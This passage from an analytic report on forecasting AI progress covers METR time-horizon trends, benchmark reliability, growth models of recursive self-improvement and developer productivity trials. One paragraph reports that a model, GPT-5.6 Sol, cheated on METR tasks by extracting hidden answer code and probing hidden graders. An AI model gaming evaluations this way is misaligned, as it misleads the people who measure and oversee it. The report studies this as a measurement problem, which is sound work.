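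The two results differ partly because the fits weight errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fit their logistic curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself. On that measure, a 20% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes counts more than 40 times as much as an error equal to GPT-4's entire four minutes. Where the curve bends therefore depends mainly on the newest few models.

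Their second model has a theory behind it. It treats a model's horizon h as a product of two technologies:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(t)\bigr)$$

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the contribution of reasoning (zero for models that do not use it), and both follow logistic curves over time. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues prove that when several such curves multiply, each starting later than the last, total ability can keep growing rapidly until the last one flattens. In their fit, the inflection point for base models is in November 2024 and the one for reasoning is in June 2026. The fitted curve for total ability stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then levels off.

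On Ge and colleagues' measure of error, where lower is better, the single logistic curve scored 27, the two-part model 204 and METR's exponential 340. They admit that this comparison is unfair, because their models have more adjustable numbers, the fits minimise different errors, and no data were held back to test any of the models. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

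OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper came out, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) called the paper effectively debunked in real time. That claim can be checked against the ceiling implied by the paper's logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 was released two months after that point with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling must be below about 4.6 hours. On METR's revised task suite, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, which would raise that limit to about seven hours.

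METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two new models, was about 12 hours, but its interval began at 5.3 hours and so did not exclude the single logistic curve's ceiling. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, in April, began at 8.5 hours, which was above the ceiling, so the curve was wrong.

The two-part model is harder to dismiss, because results from models released before July 2026 cannot distinguish it from METR's line. The Epoch Capabilities Index continued to rise at its recent pace through September, but the two curves had diverged only two months earlier. OpenAI's text-prediction scores began to improve again after GPT-5.2, which is evidence against the assumption that base models' performance has levelled off.

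The blogger Scott Alexander used the paper as his main example in the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another name for an S-shaped curve). He grants that every exponential must flatten eventually, but points out that forecasters often predict the flattening too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar installations would too, but both trends continued for years.

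Alexander suggests that people who don't understand what drives a trend use Lindy's law and expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted a years has an a/(a + s) chance of lasting at least s more years. He dates the growth of modern AI from 2019, which gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

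The same formula gives the trend a much lower chance, 41%, of lasting ten more years. The estimate also depends on what counts as the trend. The faster growth since 2024 is not yet three years old, so the formula gives it about a 60% chance of lasting two more years and less than 25% of lasting ten. Alexander recommends the rule only in the absence of better information, which the rising cost of chips provides.

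The failed forecast shows that a good fit to past data is poor evidence for a nearby ceiling. It also rules out ceilings below about eight hours on METR's tasks. But a logistic curve with a ceiling of a month or a year would have fit the same data, so the forecast's failure is little evidence about whether exponential growth will last until 2030.

Alexander's examples also favor trends that continued, because he set out to collect slowdowns predicted too soon. He does include one trend that stopped. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, then stalled at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next, so extending the earlier curve would have failed badly. Farmer and Lafond's sample is a fairer guide because its products weren't chosen to make a point about slowdowns. Beyond 11 years, their technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast,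 but they had few data at that range.

### Measuring models near the limit of the tests

The measured horizons have become much less reliable as models have improved. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, and 66 of them take a person 30 seconds or less. In the January revision, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. No task takes longer than 30 hours. According to a statistician who works with METR, replying to Moss, people have completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest are estimates.

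With so few long tasks, a few results can change a model's score a lot. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar work, even unintentionally. METR found that leaving out the tasks it had made public cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of AI research problems on which the model did unusually well.

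The fitted curve can also overstate a model's horizon. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic formula can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which stretches the curve toward longer tasks. When METR replaced every result of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Errors in the task lengths add a further upward bias, because METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks listed as longest. A rough correction for this lowers the 12-hour estimate by 25% to 40%.

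These errors affect the long-run trend far less than the recent rate. If the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 were wrong by a factor of two, the average doubling time since GPT-4 would still be between 4.0 and 5.2 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 3.2 months with the 12-hour figure and 4.0 months with the figure of 7 hours 11 minutes. Over five years, the faster rate gives a forecast about 15 times higher.

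Cheating made the measurement less reliable in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to find out how a hidden test would grade its work. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores these runs.

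| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, which amounts to more than a year of progress at recent rates. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving cheating runs out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust.

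METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, citing OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but because the conclusion relies on the trend, it cannot also be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

Even with perfect measurements, a forecast of longer horizons would rely on the assumption that tasks that take humans longer will continue to be harder for AI. This mostly holds for METR's software tasks, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays about the same. For the strongest models, their method gives nearly the same success curves as METR's, and they do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

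The link between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds at it is weaker for other kinds of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found little connection in video understanding or across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between what clients paid for freelance programming jobs and how often a model completed them, although pay ought to reflect working time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's headline result should have been its scores on tasks closer to engineers' real work.

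Tasks of equal length also differ widely in difficulty. Accounting for this spread, Moss estimated that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so it is unclear whether METR's figures are too long or too short. In Moss's forecasts, allowing for the spread delays a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the growth curve.

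There are no data on how difficulty relates to human completion time for tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay as regular as it has been. If week-long tasks are little harder than day-long ones, horizons will rise sharply with only a modest gain in ability. If difficulty starts to rise faster with task length, horizons will stall while models keep improving.

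*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method, which fits a logistic curve, to a set of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a different formula. Both ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of similar magnitude. But the paper calls the logistic curve a convenient form with no underlying account of how models solve problems, so agreement within the tested range gives little reason to trust the curve outside it.

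Very long horizons are also poorly defined. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. In METR's note on limitations, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote its original paper, asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could finish a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or do the whole job alone. METR cannot tell which from its measurements, because none of its tasks involve repeated exchanges with a person.

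### When a benchmark fills up

When the best models have nearly solved an ordinary benchmark, their scores flatten towards 100% whether or not their ability is still growing. A time horizon has no such maximum. But as models complete the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate depends more and more on the assumed shape of the curve, until METR can give only a lower bound. METR already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

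The remedy is to add harder tasks and retest some older models, so that the new series overlaps the old. But the switch can change the measured horizons of some models more than others. In January, the revised suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 56%, from 137 to 214 minutes, but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes. Between these two models, released about three months apart, the horizon grew 2.1-fold on the old suite and 1.5-fold on the new one. The intervals are wide enough that neither figure is clearly wrong, but a forecaster looking for acceleration over those three months would have drawn different conclusions from the two suites.

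Each replacement adds this kind of uncertainty, and a ten-year series will need several. Designers also choose the new tasks with current models in mind. METR says it mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in one or two years. This choice could favour some kinds of work over others.

The original paper predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, by about 2030. Checking this directly requires tasks more than five times as long as any METR has now. Having three professionals complete each of ten such tasks would take about 5,000 hours of paid work, even if every attempt succeeded.

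## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Curves fitted to past results can't show whether AI progress will speed up once AI does much of the research, so some researchers model the causes of progress. Their models describe how fast research improves AI, how much AI helps with that research, and what else the research needs. They identify the quantities that determine whether progress slows, grows steadily or accelerates, but most of these are still poorly measured.

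### From Good's machine to growth equations

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It would design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes how later writers put this into equations. The computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec modelled AI labour that speeds up improvements in computer hardware. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the human population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth.

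A hyperbolic curve can fit past data well and still predict the future badly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 1960, three researchers fitted such a curve to between 1,000 and 2,000 years of world population data. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed because of factors the curve did not include.

Good's argument also leaves out that a better designer faces harder problems, because earlier designers have already found the easy improvements. The economist Charles Jones put both effects into one equation in 1995, and most recent models of AI research start from it.

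### The Jones model

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. The rate at which researchers improve efficiency is

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where δ is the productivity of the researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers produce only 1.7 times as much. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

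With a fixed number of researchers, how efficiency grows depends on the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency, which is 1 − β here. For efficiency to keep growing by the same percentage each year, the yearly improvement must double when efficiency doubles, which requires an elasticity of exactly 1 (β = 0). If β is 1, the elasticity is zero, so researchers add the same absolute amount every year and growth is linear.

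*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measured elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress in those industries has required ever more researchers, and AI companies have met the same need by growing quickly. The paper cites estimates that their staff grows two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

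### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues then add AI to the research team. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine AI capability, C, and more capable AI helps to find further improvements in efficiency. Existing efficiency now affects new improvements in two ways, directly as in the Jones model and indirectly through capability. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes, and separate chains add up, so the total elasticity is

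$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

In each subscript the effect comes before the cause, so $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage rise in capability when efficiency rises by 1%.

Suppose 1% more efficiency directly raises new improvements by 0.4% and also raises capability by 2%. Suppose also that 1% more capability raises new improvements by 0.25%. The total effect of 1% more efficiency on new improvements is then 0.4 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.9%. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.25 rises to 0.35, the total becomes 1.1%.

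Human labour and compute stay fixed in this test. If the total elasticity is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If it equals 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises with efficiency, so the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Even if AI fully automates research, the total may not exceed 1, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Good's argument does not rule this out. The total can also exceed 1 before research is fully automated, because AI that only assists people can strengthen the loop too.

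### A worked example

Let efficiency start at 1 and grow at first at a pace of threefold a year. With a constant total elasticity ε, the equation and its solution are

$$\dot{A} = kA^{\varepsilon}, \qquad A(t) = \left[1 - (\varepsilon - 1)kt\right]^{-1/(\varepsilon - 1)}$$

where k is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and t is in years. The solution holds for any ε except 1, for which efficiency is simply $3^t$.

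| Years | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 80 | 243 | 2,900 |
| 8 | 550 | 6,561 | 1.5 billion |
| 9.1 | 1,000 | 22,000 | infinite |

After one year, the highest value is 13% above the lowest, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the efficiency estimates given earlier. After five years, the highest value is 36 times the lowest.

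The differences look smaller on a capability index. The rate derived earlier was about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each tenfold gain in effective compute. At that rate, five years of these efficiency gains would add 27, 33 or 48 points. The slowest case would still bring large improvements, but even the fastest would raise the index by less than the current trend, which includes growth in compute.

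### Where the formula fails

With an elasticity of 1.1, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about nine years. The model fails at that point, so the date should not be read as a prediction. Efficiency would be doubling every four weeks by the end of year eight and every two and a half days by the end of year nine, but large training runs take months. Ord notes that physicists often treat an infinity as a sign that a model has left something out, and he is not sure anyone in the field expects an actual infinity.

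A model that eventually fails can still be useful until then. If the curve held for eight years and then flattened, the model would have correctly described a 1.5-billion-fold rise before it became inaccurate.

Ord argues that most models omit the generation time, which is how long it takes to find an improvement, build a better system with it, and put that system to work on research. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it has a minimum, this cannot happen, however large the improvement per generation.

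Li and colleagues prove a version of this for a model in which each improvement reaches the AI workforce after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, prevents infinite growth, but growth can still be far faster than exponential. With a three-month delay and their example values, the logarithm of efficiency doubles about every 6.4 months, so a tenfold gain becomes a hundredfold gain 6.4 months later and a 10,000-fold gain 6.4 months after that.

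The usual equation gives exponential growth at ε = 1 and growth that becomes infinite in finite time at any higher value, so it cannot produce growth that is faster than exponential but always finite. Ord shows that a slightly different equation, $\dot{A} = A\log A$, can. The infinity is therefore partly a result of the mathematical form that economists find convenient, and rejecting infinite growth doesn't rule out very fast growth.

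### Whether the loop is strong enough today

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, the computing used for experiments and the computing used to run AI researchers into one quantity, research effort R. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Their ratio is the return to research. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs, which gives a return of about 1.

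The last factor, the elasticity of capability to efficiency, is about 6.5. The paper defines C as e raised to the power of the ECI, so one ECI point is a fixed percentage change in C. It takes this value from the relationship between models' training compute and their ECI, assuming that efficiency and compute contribute equally to capability. This means 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in efficiency, close to the 14 derived earlier.

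That leaves $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, which must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing two dates. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

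Even a loop that weak could eventually more than double the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency if the elasticities stayed constant, although it would not make progress self-sustaining. Each 1% gain in efficiency from more staff or computing would lead to a further 0.56% gain through better AI, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%.

### How the estimate could be wrong

The fourfold gain is probably too high. Staff reported it about their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. The survey also came from the report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Even if the figure were accurate for staff output, it would overstate the gain in research, which also needs computing. If staff account for a third of research costs, as one older estimate suggests, a fourfold gain in their output raises research effort by only about 3% per ECI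 point.

However, the return could have risen recently without the average showing it. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of those 16 points, the recent return would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

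The threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. The paper includes one estimate that efficiency across the whole training process has recently grown tenfold a year. Using that rate in the formula and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But efficiency growth that fast, combined with the growth in compute and an elasticity of 6.5, should have raised the ECI by about 24 points a year, and it rose by 15. Lowering the elasticity to match the actual rise brings the threshold back up to about 12%.

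Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has sped up more than efficiency has, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

A further assumption is that efficiency gains would continue without more training compute. Earlier work that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that new methods have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a company with fixed compute would eventually stop benefiting from new methods. But this pattern may have arisen because companies kept expanding their compute and so looked for methods that suit large runs. With fixed compute, they might look for different ones.

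A separate calculation compares making AI researchers better with running more of them. Older estimates imply that one more ECI point helps research about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the research gain per point equals that figure multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI. For the gain to reach 0.15, that share would have to be at least half, and at the lower estimate even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No company has published its share, so this test has not been done, but it would be easier to track over time than workers' opinions of their own productivity.

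### Naam's larger gap

In a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures above imply a factor of about 1.8.

Plausible changes to the inputs can produce a gap like his. Counting staff as a third of research cost raises the factor from 1.8 to about 5. Replacing the fourfold gain with the 1.4-fold to twofold gain that technical workers reported to METR raises it to between 3.6 and 7. Making both changes raises it to between 11 and 22.

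Naam also points to evidence that AI cannot yet run the research loop alone. OpenAI's agents completed only 86% of research tasks of under 15 minutes without human help, and Naam notes that Anthropic's records included no research task that AI carried out fully autonomously. This is good evidence against an autonomous loop in 2026, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because AI that needs constant supervision can still make each researcher more productive.

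For a long forecast, how fast the gap closes matters more than its present size. If the research gain per ECI point doubled every year, a 1.8-fold gap would close in ten months and a tenfold gap in a little over three years. If the gain stopped rising, neither gap would close. Only a series of measurements over time could show how fast the gain is rising, if at all, and nobody has one yet.

### Whether AI labour can replace computing

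Companies that automate research could soon have far more AI researchers than experiments to give them. If careful thought can take the place of experiments, progress continues. If every idea needs a large test run, the extra researchers wait for computing time. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe both possibilities with one formula for research effort:

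$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here K is research compute, L is human and artificial labour, and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows but compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

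| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no rise | no rise |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort. Progress can then explode only if each discovery makes the next one easier by more than enough to sustain growth. If that were true, a constant team of human researchers would already have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, fixed compute no longer limits research effort, and an explosion depends on whether more labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

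The estimate of σ, 2.58, is based on 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, from various years between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, which means that computing and staff are substitutes.

The result reverses when the analysis counts experiments instead of computing. Leading models have grown so quickly that one experiment close to their size has become more expensive, even relative to staff. Yet companies have spent a rising share of their money on such experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace large experiments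 at all.

The data aren't good enough to show which of these answers is right. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They calculate the number of large experiments from this ratio, so the second version in effect assumes that the number never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over the decade. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

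Limits other than computing could matter first. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, a much lower level than when people were paid to do the work. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits an argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that adding agents and computing to a problem brings more friction and repeated work. In the Jones model, this would correspond to a low value of λ.

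In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are less worried about bottlenecks because their model lets other research sectors and the wider economy respond. Better AI also improves hardware research, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this growth if automation spreads quickly enough. The result depends on the economy turning AI progress into more research inputs through revenue and investment, which happens more slowly than changes in software.

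A shortage of computing power is therefore most likely to hold back a sudden acceleration over a year or two, when the supply of chips is nearly fixed. Over ten years, companies can build more chips if they are able and willing to pay.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

So far we have treated capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates the narrow capability that helps to improve algorithms from the broad capability that produces economic value. Only the narrow kind enters the feedback condition. AI could therefore speed up its own development by getting better at mathematics and optimising code, while its ability to run a project or judge a business plan improved at the old rate.

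They consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. It could mislead forecasters, because the ECI and METR's time horizons are weighted towards the same kinds of work and would rise sharply first. Anyone who extrapolated those trends would predict economic effects that might not arrive. However, the acceleration may not stay narrow. A narrow system searching for better benchmark scores could discover, for example, a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

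Acceleration can also be real and temporary. Suppose training involves two processes, each responsible for half the computing cost, and AI can improve only one of them. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency A satisfies

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training. A tenfold improvement in one makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Even a thousandfold improvement doesn't quite double efficiency, because the unimproved process then accounts for nearly all the cost. If efficiency normally triples each year, the entire gain equals less than eight months of ordinary progress.

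Some methods can also only be improved so far. If the code that runs calculations on a company's chips uses half of their capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new model designs, where testing takes many. A year of unusually fast progress could therefore come from gains that are about to run out, and at the time it may look the same as the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

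### How late a warning would come

Equations like the ones above give a single date for infinite growth. Li and colleagues replace the smooth progress in these equations with separate discoveries that arrive at random. Each discovery multiplies efficiency by some factor, and discoveries arrive faster as efficiency rises. Whether growth explodes still depends on the total elasticity, but the model gives a range of possible dates instead of one.

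One illustration uses values from a working paper by Chan and colleagues, in which AI does all the research, the total elasticity is 1.39 and efficiency initially doubles about every 4.5 months. In the smooth equation, efficiency then becomes infinite after 16.7 months. With random discoveries, the date depends on the size of each discovery.

| Gain from each discovery | Average date | 90% range | Chance within a year |
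|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Twofold | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

If progress comes from many small discoveries, their effects average out and the date is almost certain. The date is very uncertain if progress depends on a few large breakthroughs, even for someone who knows every number in the model. Li and colleagues have no data on which case resembles AI research, and they state that none of these dates is a forecast.

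They also ask when an observer could tell this acceleration from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The observer knows the initial rate of discovery, sees every discovery as it happens, and knows exactly what acceleration would look like.

| Gain from each discovery | Discoveries needed | Average time to detection | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
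| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twofold | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If discoveries are large, proof comes when almost no time is left. Real observers would usually need longer, because they see benchmark scores and product releases instead of individual discoveries. Li and colleagues expect the test to need about 60% more discoveries if the initial rate is unknown, though they have not proved this. However, people inside AI companies have evidence that the model leaves out, such as how much of the work AI is doing.

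Uncertainty about the elasticity affects the dates even more than randomness does. Li and colleagues use a published 90% interval for the strength of the loop, which runs from well below the threshold to well above it. Under their assumptions, growth has a 26% chance of never exploding. If it does explode, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The overall chance of no explosion within ten years of full automation is therefore about 31%.

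The average wait is infinite, even counting only the cases in which growth eventually explodes, because growth with an elasticity just above 1 can take almost any length of time to explode. An average date from such a model is therefore meaningless, so forecasters should give a median or the chance of an event by a stated year. All these waits begin when AI takes over the research, so uncertainty about that date adds to the uncertainty about when growth explodes.

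The relative uncertainty also doesn't shrink as the date approaches. If each discovery doubles efficiency, the time left has a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times the current average wait for the next discovery, however far the process has gone. A government that needs twelve months to respond and wants a 95% chance of being ready would have to start while efficiency still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The illustration begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so a government that started then would already be too late to have that chance.

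## Trials and surveys of how much AI helps researchers

Self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much each gain in AI capability adds to research output, which nobody has measured directly. Researchers have instead timed programmers with and without AI, asked technical workers what they gain from it, and given AI agents whole research tasks.

### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 to measure how AI affected the speed of experienced programmers. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects (software whose code is public) for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks that their projects needed, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed,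 the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Defining the tasks before the coin flip made the result easier to interpret. Earlier studies counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can increase both without anyone getting more useful work done.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer on tasks when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off in their forecasts. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

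Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, so AI helped less than it would on a small new program.

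The 19% figure applies to tools now well over a year out of date. Developers' beliefs differed from the measured result by about 40 percentage points, which is still useful to know because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

### How selection hid the effect in the second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time, but METR thinks both results probably understate the benefit.

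The trial missed the people and tasks that AI could have helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 14.5, a saving of 27.5%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of METR's trial, the trial finds a saving of only 5%, however carefully METR measures the rest.

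The first trial had some of this bias too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. In the second trial, time was also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

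*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of METR's data, estimated a 6% speed-up overall, 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten most, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If the tasks that developers didn't submit had similar speed-ups, including them would not change the average much. But one participant told METR about avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours by hand. The data cannot show how common such unsubmitted tasks were.

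Taken at face value, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster would mean developers had become about 1.45 times as fast between the two trials. The intervals overlap, so the data are also consistent with no change.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers about the value of their work with and without AI. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. Other ways of asking about value in 2026 gave medians as low as 1.4 times.

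When METR asked how much AI sped up people's work, the median answer was a factor of 3. The speedup differs from the gain in value because people choose different tasks once AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes that would have taken two days by hand. That is about a hundred times faster, but the project may have needed only a simple chart. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such tasks "Cadillac tasks". Time saved on the tasks people do now therefore overstates the gain in value, while time saved on the tasks they did before AI understates it.

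There are good reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be keener on AI than the rest. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave lower values than any other group. Of the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, METR could find public output from two, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

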